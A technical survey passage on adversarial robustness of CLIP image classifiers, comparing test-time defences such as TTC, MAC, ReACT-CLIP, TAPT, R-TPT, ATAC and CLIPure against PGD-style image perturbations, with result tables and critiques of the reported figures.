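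If Tsipras and colleagues are right about photographs, a robust CLIP encoder should remain less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one trained on the same data, however much data there is, and the gap should be largest on tasks that depend on faint features. If Yang and colleagues are right, better data and training should keep narrowing the gap, at least at perturbation budgets this small.

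The Tiny-ImageNet row of Xing and colleagues' table comes closest to the trade-off that both sides have in mind, because the training and test images are of the same kind. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.06% there and TeCoA 70.86%, 6.2 points lower. The gap grew to 13.2 points when TeCoA was trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. On the 16 zero-shot datasets, TeCoA was 15.6 points behind ordinary fine-tuning even when trained at 1/255. So even if the 6.2-point loss were unavoidable, much of the accuracy that users of zero-shot classification lose would come from poor transfer to other data. The rise of TeCoA-2 to 80.2% on ImageNet doesn't refute the trade-off, because CLIP had never trained on ImageNet's labels, and a CLIP fine-tuned on them without attacks might well have scored higher still.

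Other results support Yang and colleagues. With the same loss, dataset and budget as the original TeCoA, Schlarmann and colleagues raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 54.6% to 70.3% and robust accuracy at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2% by using more attack steps, fewer epochs and a different optimiser. Both figures rose by more than 15 points, so the earlier encoder was well short of any limit that theory might impose. More data also raised both clean and robust accuracy for AdvFLYP. The ΔCLIP results can't show that the gap has closed, because there is no ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison.

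Some reports that the trade-off has vanished need a different explanation. *ATAC* (2025) presents a test-time defence and reports robust accuracy that is often higher than the defence's own clean accuracy, and even higher than the original CLIP's. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the same system's clean accuracy under a full-strength attack, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged. *ATAC* suggests that this happens because the attack pushes the image directly away from its true class, which leaves a trace that the defence can use to reverse the push. An attack computed against the whole system, including the defence, might not leave such a trace.

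## Test-time defences that change the image

A test-time defence leaves the encoder unchanged, so any clean accuracy it loses comes from how it changes each incoming image. Most of the defences in this section add a small change meant to undo the attacker's. The defender doesn't know which images have been attacked, and a change that corrects the prediction on an attacked image can cause a clean one to be misclassified. In all the results below, the attacker has the encoder's weights but computes the attack without accounting for the defence.

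### Four simple baselines

The best-known of these defences is test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing and colleagues compared with four simpler ones. The simplest adds random noise of up to 4/255 to every image. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) averages the model's answers over mirrored and cropped copies. Anti-adversary changes the image to raise its similarity to whichever class currently scores highest, which makes a correct answer harder to overturn but can also reinforce a wrong one. Hedge Defense changes the image to raise the cross-entropy for all candidate classes. Its developers had found that the loss is smoother around the true class, so the change should affect that class least.

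The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 16 datasets under a 10-step PGD attack. Kim and Um (2026) reprint some of these results in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* and identify the encoder as ViT-B/32.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Random noise | 61.61 | 3.86 | 0.06 |
| TTE | 61.79 | 33.28 | 7.79 |
| Anti-adversary | 57.35 | 12.01 | 0.53 |
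| Hedge Defense | 56.62 | 13.81 | 1.19 |
| TTC, two steps | 59.75 | 39.17 | – |
| TTC, five steps | 55.99 | – | 20.63 |

TTE does surprisingly well at 1/255. It reaches 85% of TTC's robust accuracy without losing any clean accuracy, and it beats TTC on CIFAR-10 by 41.35% to 28.75%. But its results vary more, with a standard deviation in average robust accuracy of about four points over three runs, against 0.02 for TTC. Hedge Defense takes 20 gradient steps per image, ten times as many as two-step TTC, and still does much worse. It was designed for adversarially trained models, so it may not suit the original CLIP.

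### False stability

TTC is based on a difference in how the embeddings of clean and attacked images respond to random noise. Xing and colleagues added noise to both kinds of image and compared $\tau$, the distance the embedding moves divided by its length. With noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. Xing and colleagues call this effect false stability, and they found it in samples of 100 images from each of the 16 datasets. With much stronger noise, $\tau$ rose steeply for attacked images.

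They explain this by the encoder's gradients, which determine how far small noise moves an embedding. PGD moves the image in the directions to which the loss responds most, so an attacked image ends up where the encoder is already strongly activated along those directions. Random noise is spread over all pixel values and has only a tiny component along any one of those directions. Xing and colleagues conclude that noise must move the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones.

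The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because random noise also has only a tiny component along any given direction when the image is clean. The case for false stability therefore rests on the measurements. These conflict with the paper that introduced Hedge Defense, which found that small noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones. Xing and colleagues attribute their own result to multi-step attacks such as PGD.

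### The counterattack, step by step

TTC uses false stability to pick out suspicious images, then pushes their embeddings away from where the attacker left them.

1. Embed the incoming image $x$ and keep the result, $\phi(x)$, as the anchor.
2. Draw random noise $\delta^0$ of up to 4/255, embed the noisy image and compute $\tau$.
3. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
4. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, take two PGD steps from $\delta^0$ that increase the distance from the anchor. Keep the total change within 4/255 of the incoming image.
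5. Average the initial noise and the results of the steps, giving later ones more weight. Add the average to the incoming image and classify that.

The push in step 4 maximises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|$$

This is nearly the same maximisation that generates FARE's training attacks, except that the defender runs it on an image that may already have been attacked. Like FARE's attack, it needs no labels or prompts and has to start from a random point.

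For $N$ steps, the weighted sum in step 5 is

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\sum_{j=0}^{N} w_j\,\delta^j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\beta j}}{\sum_{i=0}^{N}e^{\beta i}}$$

With two steps and the default $\beta=2$, the initial noise gets a weight of 1.6%, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%. The averaging therefore changes little. Raising $\beta$ to 3, which puts still more weight on the last step, raised average robust accuracy only from 39.17% to 39.65%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduced accuracy by about four points.

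The objective doesn't direct the image towards the right class. In the toy example, pushing the attacked cat away from its embedding could move it back towards "cat" or further away, past "dog". Xing and colleagues speculate that the attacked image is stuck in a small "toxic" region and that a well-trained encoder offers a way out. The results suggest that the push often leads back to the right class, but they don't show why.

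TTC also works against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses a different loss from PGD. Robust accuracy under CW was 38.17% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, almost the same as under PGD. Under PGD at the same budget, TTC had a higher average accuracy than all three fine-tuned encoders, though the attacker had full knowledge of those defences and none of TTC.

### What TTC costs on clean images

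TTC's average clean accuracy falls by only 1.76 points with two steps, but the change varies widely between datasets. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | CLIP | Random noise | TTC, two steps | TTC, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12 | 81.18 | 81.18 | 81.18 |
| EuroSAT | 42.59 | 53.24 | 53.24 | 53.24 |
| Food101 | 83.88 | 83.44 | 82.18 | 80.00 |
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 59.34 | 49.39 | 34.00 |
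| Oxford Pets | 87.44 | 87.41 | 83.35 | 64.70 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02 | 52.14 | 48.16 | 41.52 |
| SUN397 | 58.50 | 59.69 | 55.13 | 46.68 |
| **Average, 16 datasets** | 61.51 | 61.61 | 59.75 | 55.99 |

The random-noise column shows how much of TTC's loss in clean accuracy comes from noise and how much from counterattacks. On CIFAR-10, TTC has the same clean accuracy as random noise, so the counterattack hardly ever started on a clean image. The loss of 3.94 points comes from step 3, which leaves the noise in every image that TTC doesn't counterattack. On ImageNet, noise barely lowers accuracy, and practically all of the 10.3-point loss comes from counterattacks on clean images that the threshold wrongly flagged. With five counterattack steps, the counterattack on those images is stronger and the ImageNet loss rises to 25.7 points.

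Including EuroSAT lowers TTC's average loss of clean accuracy. Noise raises CLIP's accuracy on this dataset's satellite photographs by more than ten points, an effect unrelated to the counterattack. Without EuroSAT, the average loss is about 2.5 points with two steps and more than 6.5 with five.

The threshold sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues chose 0.2 by looking at clean images, then tested other values with two steps against an attack at 1/255.

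| Threshold | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, robust | Average, robust | Average, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.15% | 18.95% | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.15 | 7.62% | 33.06% | 31.84% | 61.00% |
| 0.20 | 28.75% | 38.41% | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.30 | 50.10% | 40.66% | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.40 | 52.36% | 40.91% | 44.52% | 47.75% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 5.35 points and lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. At 0.15, TTC is slightly worse than TTE on both measures, so its lead over simple averaging depends on accepting some loss of clean accuracy.

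No single threshold suits every dataset. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.2 misses many attacked images, and raising it to 0.4 nearly doubles robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the same increase adds only 2.5 points, because 0.2 already catches most of the attacked images that the push can repair, along with many clean ones. A user with a new list of classes has no easy way to know which case applies.

The number of steps poses a similar problem. TTC works best with fewer than three steps on most datasets against a 1/255 attack, and further steps do harm. It needs more steps against a 4/255 attack. Xing and colleagues used two steps for the weaker attack and five for the stronger, but a defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in deployment. They recommend at most three steps when the budget is unknown, so neither the clean accuracy of 59.75% nor the robust accuracy of 20.63% at 4/255 describes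 a system that uses one setting against both attacks.

### Better gates

Later work has mostly tried to fix the gate, the rule that decides which images get the counterattack. TTC's published results depend heavily on this rule. Kim and Um measured an average robust accuracy of 4.3% for TTC on ViT-L/14 across eight datasets, under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured 69.7% for TTC with the same datasets, attack and architecture.

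The gate is a more likely cause than the encoders' different pre-training data. Kim and Um used the released default settings. Malik and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.2 but computed $\tau$ with noise of 2/255, half TTC's usual level. Weaker noise moves embeddings less, so more images fall below the threshold and get the counterattack. The clean accuracies fit this explanation, as TTC lost 2.6 points in Kim and Um's test (from 69.1% to 66.5%) but 14.4 in Malik and colleagues' test (from 76.1% to 61.7%).

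Kim and Um may also have used fewer steps than Malik and colleagues, who used five. On ViT-B/32, Kim and Um's version of TTC lost 10.4 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, which matches the loss with two steps rather than five.

#### High-noise drift gating

Malik and colleagues replaced TTC's gate with one that uses the opposite signal. Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images move slightly less than those of clean images, but the two groups overlap heavily. Under stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images move more, and the gap is much wider. The same reversal appeared with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, colour changes and geometric changes such as shifts and rotations.

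They suggest that an attack puts the image in a small, isolated region of the embedding space. Weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise moves it a long way back towards the region of ordinary images. A clean image starts in a broad region, and noise only moves it around within that region. Adding strong noise to attacked images brought their embeddings much closer to those of clean images, which supports this explanation. The gap between clean and attacked images also largely disappeared in adversarially trained encoders, where such fragile regions should be rarer.

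The new gate adds noise of up to 24/255 and measures how far the embedding moves. If the distance exceeds 0.85, TTC applies its counterattack. Otherwise CLIP classifies the original image, without the noise that TTC would have left in it. The table gives the results in per cent for ViT-L/14 pre-trained on DataComp-1B, averaged over eight datasets, under 100-step PGD at 4/255.

| Defence | Clean | Robust |
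|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| TTC without a gate | 21.3 | 70.9 |
| TTC with its own gate | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| TTC with the high-noise gate | 73.2 | 69.6 |

The first two rows show that counterattacking every image removes most of CLIP's clean accuracy, which is why TTC needs a gate. The new gate recovers 11.5 points of that accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. It exempted 90.34% of clean images from the counterattack and requires one additional pass through the encoder.

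Malik and colleagues chose the noise strength and the threshold on the same eight datasets, so the size of the gain may be slightly overstated. However, the gate also transferred to ImageNet and four of its variants, where it raised the mean of clean and robust accuracy from 56.1% to 66.2%.

Random noise looks like a better defence in the same experiments than it did in Xing and colleagues' tests. Noise of 4/255 does nothing against an attack of the same size, but adding noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 60.5%. Clean accuracy was then about 65.5%, higher than with TTC and its original gate. On this encoder, at least, noise provides most of TTC's robustness without any gradient computation.

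#### ReACT-CLIP

A gate only switches a defence on or off, but weak and strong attacks may need corrections of different sizes. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both whether to apply a correction and how large it should be. It corrects the embedding rather than the image, but it developed from the same work on noise and drift.

ReACT-CLIP adds Gaussian noise to the image at two strengths, with standard deviations of about 5 and 13 brightness levels. With $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ for the distances by which the embedding moves, the relative drift is

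$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

If the distances are 0.50 and 0.60, $r$ is 0.2. An attacked image that moves very little under weak noise but a lot under strong noise has a much larger $r$. On average, $r$ increases with the size of the attack.

The method then makes ten copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their embeddings. The noise has a standard deviation of $0.03+0.042\,r$ for pixel values from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, this is about 10 levels for $r=0.2$ and about 29 for $r=2$. Finally, the method moves the image's embedding towards the average and past it, by twice the distance between them. Suppose the attacked cat's embedding is at (0.96, 0.28) and its noisy copies average to (0.88, 0.44). Going twice as far gives (0.80, 0.60), where the cat was before the attack.

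The correction is applied only if $r+J$ is at least 0.7. $J$ uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, to compare CLIP's class probabilities before and after a slight random shift, rotation or rescaling of the image, sometimes with added blur, noise or colour changes. These probabilities tend to change more for attacked images than for clean ones, even when the attack is weak and $r$ is small.

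The ablations used ViT-B/32, 12 datasets and 10-step PGD. With a fixed noise level, robust accuracy was 46.85% at 4/255 but only 10.64% at 16/255. Letting the noise depend on $r$ raised these figures to 61.76% and 60.50%. Adding $J$ to the gate raised clean accuracy from 62.52% to 65.38%, compared with 66.52% for undefended CLIP, and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 53.82% to 58.47%. Among the clean images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, the share left unchanged rose from 74% to 95%.

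Some features of these tests favour the defence. The calibration used attacked images from Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets. The attack targeted only images that undefended CLIP classified correctly, and the remaining third went through the defence without being attacked. Any of those that the defence corrected counted towards robust accuracy. ReACT-CLIP also loses more clean accuracy on ImageNet and its four variants, where it averages 45.78%, compared with the 50.6% that Kim and Um measured for undefended ViT-B/32.

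### Changing the push

DOC counterattacks as TTC does, but also explores directions at right angles to the gradient. TTC's two or five steps along the gradient search only a small region around the image, and TTC has no alternative if the gradient leads to another wrong class. In the ReACT-CLIP paper's tests on ViT-B/32, DOC's robust accuracy was 11.3 points higher than TTC's at 1/255 and 9.1 points higher at 4/255, with nearly the same clean accuracy. At 8/255 there was almost no difference (9.77% against 9.74%).

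A better perturbation doesn't help clean images that should have been left unchanged. On ImageNet and its four variants, clean accuracy was 35.66% with DOC and 35.60% with TTC, about 15 percentage points below Kim and Um's figure for undefended CLIP.

FPT-Noise changes the strength of the push instead of its direction. Adjusting the strength for each image could make it easier to choose between two and five steps, but the right strength has to be estimated from the image itself. Like the gate, FPT-Noise therefore faces the problem of measuring what an attacker has done without seeing the original.

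Kim and Um's method, MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack), changes both the push and the gate. It works as follows.

1. Make a second view of the image by rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting and rescaling it slightly. Blur, noise and colour changes are each added half of the time.
2. Push each view away from its own embedding with four PGD steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255.
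3. Apply another random transformation to each view and measure how far its embedding moves, as a fraction of its length. Kim and Um call this fraction $d$ the corruption degree.
4. Multiply each push by a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with $d$.
5. Classify both views and average the cosines for each class.

The weight is a smooth function of $d$,

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-0.7)/0.01}}$$

but with these settings it is almost a switch. It rises from 5% at $d=0.67$ to 95% at $d=0.73$. Like the high-noise gate, and unlike TTC's, it treats a large movement as the sign of an attack.

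With ViT-B/32 on ten datasets, MAC reached 58.7% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255. Undefended CLIP scored 58.9% and 0.0%, and TTC with its default settings scored 56.6% and 6.8%. On ImageNet, MAC reduced clean accuracy only from 62.2% to 61.7%, avoiding most of the loss seen with TTC. With ViT-L/14 on eight datasets, MAC scored 67.3% clean and 61.4% robust accuracy.

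Kim and Um attribute TTC's weakness partly to its reliance on a single, corrupted view. In their ablations, however, the gate made a larger difference than the number of views. Using two views instead of one added nearly five points of robust accuracy, while MAC's measure of corruption gave 37.7 points more than TTC's noise-based one. Removing the rotations, shifts and rescaling reduced robust accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0%, even with the blur, noise and colour changes still in place. Slightly moving an image evidently disrupts an attack far more than lightly altering its pixel values, which may also be why simple crops and flips work so well in TTE.

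MAC took 0.14 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, compared with 0.08 for TTC and 0.06 for CLIP alone. MAC therefore took just over twice as long as CLIP, although its four gradient steps on two views should multiply the encoder's work by much more than that. The encoder probably accounts for only a small part of CLIP's 0.06 seconds, so the slowdown could be larger in a service that keeps its graphics cards busy.

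### Image frequencies

CSR checks an image's frequencies for signs of an attack, instead of its response to noise. Low frequencies are patterns that vary slowly from pixel to pixel and make up broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies vary quickly and make up edges and fine texture. Much of an object's shape survives when a filter removes the highest frequencies, but an attack that relies on fine patterns may not. Filtering could therefore move an attacked image's embedding further than a clean one's. The obvious risk is with fine-grained classes, whose distinguishing details also lie partly in the high frequencies.

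### The successors on the same tests

The ReACT-CLIP paper has the widest comparison of these methods. It covers 12 datasets, using ViT-B/32 as the model and 10-step PGD as the attack. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
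| DOC | 62.87 | 43.65 | 32.44 | 9.77 | 2.08 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

The table probably uses the five-step version of TTC, because its clean accuracy nearly matches the 62.5% from Xing and colleagues' five-step results on the same 12 datasets. Their two-step version averaged about 40.6% on those datasets at 1/255, eight points more than in the table. TTC configured for a strong attack thus seems to overshoot on a weak one.

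MAC and ReACT-CLIP are both more accurate under attack at 4/255 than at 1/255. This can't happen under the strongest possible attack, because a budget of 4/255 permits every change that a budget of 1/255 permits. The likely reason is that stronger attacks make embeddings less stable and so trigger the gate more reliably than weaker ones. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 could therefore do more damage to MAC by using only a quarter of it.

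The same goes for ReACT-CLIP's nearly constant 60%. A change of 16/255 can alter an image far more than one of 1/255, and the defence still works because these particular attacks leave a clear trace. AutoAttack, again computed on undefended CLIP, gave similar figures on nine of the datasets, with 57.85% at 1/255 and 58.96% at 16/255. AutoAttack is stronger against CLIP, but the images it produces are no harder to detect or correct.

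DI²-FGSM can be harder to undo than ordinary PGD, even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. It randomly resizes the image during the attack, which favours changes that still work after small geometric transformations. It cut MAC's robust accuracy at 4/255 to 21.3%, compared with the 45.2% that Kim and Um measured under ordinary PGD.

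## Test-time defences that change the prompt or the embedding

A defence can change one of the two things CLIP compares, the class prompts or the image embedding, instead of adding a counter-perturbation to the image. Most such defences still make altered copies of the image, called views, but use them only to work out this change. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker again has the encoder's weights and computes the attack against the undefended model.

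### Tuning the prompt for each image

The words "a photo of a" enter CLIP's text encoder as four vectors. Prompt tuning adjusts these vectors and leaves the weights of both encoders fixed. TPT, a 2022 method designed for unusual images rather than attacked ones, tunes the vectors afresh for every query.

1. Make 63 random variations of the image, for example by cropping and flipping, which gives 64 views with the original.
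2. Classify every view with the ordinary prompt and keep the most confident ones.
3. Average the class probabilities of the views kept, and compute the entropy of that average.
4. Take one gradient step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy.
5. Classify the image with the tuned prompt, then restore the original prompt for the next query.

The entropy of a set of class probabilities is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Lowering it makes the prediction more confident and requires no label.

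TPT does not defend against attacks. An attacked image usually gets a confident wrong answer, so it passes the selection in step 2. Tuning the text prompt then shifts the class boundaries slightly but leaves the image embedding where the attacker put it, usually far on the wrong side.

### TAPT

*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns prompt tuning into a defence with two additions. First, it can tune visual prompts as well as text prompts. Visual prompts are extra vectors that enter the image encoder along with the image patches, and unlike text prompts, they change the image embedding. Second, it adds a loss that compares the encoder's internal outputs with statistics computed beforehand on ImageNet.

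For each of the encoder's $L$ layers, TAPT computes the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the outputs over the selected views. It measures their distance from stored values:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mu_l-\mu_{\text{adv},l}\|_1+\|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_{\text{adv},l}^2\|_1\Big)$$

The stored values in $L_{\text{adv}}$ come from an encoder with adversarially trained prompts. A second term, $L_{\text{clean}}$, has the same form but uses values from an encoder with ordinarily trained prompts. The full objective is

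$$L_{\text{TAPT}}=L_{\text{entropy}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

with $\alpha=0.5$. TAPT makes 64 views, keeps the most confident tenth (about six) and takes a single step.

With ViT-B/16 and separate prompts for the two encoders, CLIP classified 17.2% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 1/255 using the starting prompts alone, averaged over 11 datasets. One tuning step raised this to 53.8%. On clean images, the same version beat the fixed, adversarially trained prompts by 10.4 points on average. But Wang and colleagues compare clean accuracy only with those prompts, not with undefended CLIP, so it's unclear whether TAPT lowers CLIP's clean accuracy.

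A stronger attack leaves much less. Kim and Um measured 12.3% for TAPT over ten datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255.

Resetting the prompts after each image turns out to be essential. The table gives TAPT's robust accuracy for different intervals between resets.

| Reset after | ImageNet | Ten zero-shot datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 49.92% | 47.85% |
| Every 8 images | 51.14% | 47.53% |
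| Every 32 images | 51.62% | 44.50% |
| Never | 0.48% | 3.79% |

Wang and colleagues write that tuning the prompts continuously, without frequent resets, can further improve robustness, but their results support this only for short intervals between resets, and mainly on ImageNet. They still recommend resetting the prompts after every image, because an attacker could otherwise submit images that spoil them for later queries.

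### R-TPT

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, trace part of TPT's weakness to its objective. The entropy of an average prediction $\bar p$ over a set $B$ of views splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}H(p^b)+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)$$

Lowering the first part makes each view's prediction more confident, and lowering the second makes the views agree. Suppose the attacked cat image gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, while a cropped view gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.30. The average favours "dog" with 0.645, so making the views agree pulls the crop's prediction towards the attacker's answer.

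R-TPT therefore drops the second part. In the example, the attacked image has an entropy of 0.06, against 0.61 for the crop, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the crop and strengthens "cat". This helps only if the crop is right, because a crop that leaned slightly towards "dog" would become more confident in the wrong answer.

R-TPT's other change is to classify all 64 views and not just the original. It weights each view by its reliability, the average cosine between its embedding $f$ and the embeddings $g_1,\dots,g_K$ of its $K$ nearest neighbours among the views:

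$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\cos(f,g_1)+\dots+\cos(f,g_K)}{K}$$

A softmax over the reliabilities gives the weights. An attacked original image usually lies far from its crops, and Sheng and colleagues show an example in which its weight is close to zero. A plain softmax over cosines could make one weight at most about 7.4 times another, so the code probably multiplies the reliabilities by a large factor before the softmax. *ATAC* points out that views sharing the same wrong answer can form a tight cluster, and R-TPT would then give them high weights.

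The next table gives averages over seven datasets for ViT-B/16 under 100-step PGD at 4/255. MTA combines the views without prompt tuning, by searching for the densest cluster of embeddings.

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| TPT | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain average over 64 views | 63.4% | 35.2% |
| MTA | 67.7% | 30.7% |
| R-TPT | 66.4% | 43.7% |

These averages leave out an eighth dataset, FGVC Aircraft, on which the paper reports that every method, even undefended CLIP, has the same accuracy with and without the attack. That must be a mistake, since Kim and Um found that such an attack reduces CLIP's accuracy on this dataset to 0.0%. Otherwise, their tests closely reproduce R-TPT's results. On the same seven datasets with ViT-B/32, they measured a robust accuracy of 39.8% for R-TPT, and its developers measured 39.1%.

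Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from the augmented views of the image rather than from the prompt tuning in its name. Sheng and colleagues tested this by switching parts of the method on and off, using a ResNet-50 encoder, ImageNet and four of its variants, and a weak attack (7-step PGD at 1/255).

| Parts in use | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 47.2% | 0.7% |
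| Averaging | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Averaging and prompt tuning | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Weighted averaging | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Weighted averaging and prompt tuning | 47.1% | 35.4% |

Once the weights are in place, tuning the prompt adds only 2.0 points of robust accuracy and 2.3 of clean accuracy. The row for prompt tuning alone matches TPT's results exactly, so it probably uses TPT's objective. If so, the ablation doesn't show how much the new objective contributes.

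### The time that prompt tuning takes

Every image needs its own prompts, so a server can't process many images together in the usual way. Reported times, shown in the table in seconds per image, vary widely. R-TPT's developers used an RTX 3090 graphics card, the ATAC tests ran on an RTX A6000, and TAPT's developers and Kim and Um used an A100.

| Method | Developers' own tests | ATAC tests | Kim and Um's tests |
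|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| TTC | – | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| TAPT | 0.10 to 0.17 extra | – | 3.57 |
| R-TPT, 64 views | 0.58 | 0.92 | 6.73 |
| MTA | – | – | 6.68 |

MTA computes no gradients, yet it takes as long as R-TPT in the last column. It uses up to 127 views, and making and embedding that many is evidently slow even without tuning. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, reducing R-TPT's views from 64 to 16 cut its time from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds and lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.0% to 40.0%.

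Tuning also uses more memory because it has to store gradients. Kim and Um measured 0.18 GB per image for CLIP, 1.89 GB for R-TPT and 8.87 GB for TAPT.

### ATAC: correcting the embedding

ATAC skips prompts and gradients and corrects the image embedding directly. It makes five views, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. With $f_x$ for the embedding of the incoming image and $f_{x_i}$ for those of the views, it computes the drifts

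$$d_i=f_x-f_{x_i},\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

and measures how well they agree:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

If $\tau$ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with $f^*=f_x+\alpha\bar d$, scaled to length 1, with $\alpha=7$. Otherwise it leaves the embedding alone.

The idea is that rotating or mirroring an attacked image weakens the attack, so all five views move back in roughly the same direction. A clean image has no attack to undo, so its views drift in different directions. Five drifts of equal length at right angles would give a $\tau$ of 0.45. For $\tau$ to reach 0.85, their average pairwise cosine must be about 0.65.

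However, the correction as printed has the wrong sign. Suppose the attacked cat image's embedding is (0.96, 0.28) and its views average (0.88, 0.44), so the mean drift is (0.08, −0.16). Adding seven times this drift moves the embedding further from "cat", while subtracting it gives (0.40, 1.40), which is closest to "cat". The sign is probably a misprint, since the paper's explanation depends on reversing the attack.

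A factor of seven also moves the embedding far past those of the views. ATAC's prediction then depends more on the direction of the drift, which reflects how the attack moved the embedding, than on the original embedding. This fits the finding that accuracy hardly changes once $\alpha$ reaches 3.

*ATAC* reports the following averages for ViT-B/32 over 13 datasets under 10-step PGD. Where two clean figures appear, the first is from the test at 1/255 and the second is from the test at 4/255.

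| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.57% | 3.16% | 0.11% |
| TTE | 62.96% | 35.40% | 8.63% |
| TTC | 61.44% / 58.65% | 37.99% | 19.74% |
| R-TPT | 60.37% | 50.65% | 33.05% |
| ATAC | 61.37% / 60.20% | 59.99% | 80.94% |

TTC has two clean accuracy figures because it used more steps against the stronger attack. ATAC also has two, but they should be the same because its stated settings didn't change between tests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. ATAC is fast, at 0.018 seconds per image, but that is still about five times as long as CLIP alone took in the same tests.

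The 80.94% depends heavily on the trace that ordinary PGD leaves when it pushes the image away from its true class. Further tests at 4/255 on six of the datasets used attacks that reveal less about the true class.

| Attack | Robust accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 81.36% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.13% |
| PGD that maximises the change in the embedding | 37.51% |
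| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

None of these attackers knows about the defence. Targeting a particular wrong class, which many attackers would want to do anyway, is enough to cut ATAC's robust accuracy by more than half. Attacks designed against ATAC reduce its robust accuracy even further.

The choice of views matters as much for ATAC as it did for MAC. On five datasets, replacing the rotations and mirror image with colour changes reduced ATAC's robust accuracy from 76.63% to 2.74%.

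### CLIPure and its correction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, apply purification to the embedding. Purification moves an attacked input towards what a model considers a likely ordinary input. With $u$ for the image embedding scaled to length 1, each of ten steps is

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial u}$$

where $z$ is the unscaled embedding and $\log p(z)$ is an estimate of how likely it is. The two versions of CLIPure estimate this differently. CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine between the image embedding and the embedding of "a photo of a." with no class name. CLIPure-Diff uses DiffusionPrior, a part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that learned to remove noise from CLIP image embeddings. The better it predicts the noise added to an embedding, the more likely it considers that embedding.

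Zhang and colleagues later added an appendix explaining that an error in their code had produced CLIPure-Cos's reported robustness. The original results on ImageNet were 76.3% clean accuracy and 72.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the method took 1.14 times as long as CLIP. They had meant the attacker to compute gradients through the whole defence, but the code cut the gradient off at the purification steps, so the attack lacked the information it needed.

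Under the gradient-free Square Attack at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos classified 3.56% of images correctly over 13 datasets, about the same as undefended CLIP (3.61%), while CLIPure-Diff classified 59.89% correctly. But CLIPure-Diff fell to 0.1% against an attack that runs the purification normally and treats it as having no effect when computing gradients. It therefore offers some protection against attackers who can only query the system, but practically none against those who have the weights. FARE and TeCoA have the same reported clean accuracy as each other on every dataset in the new tests, and it is almost identical to CLIP's. They can't be properly fine-tuned encoders, so CLIPure-Diff's reported lead over them isn't evidence that it is a better defence.

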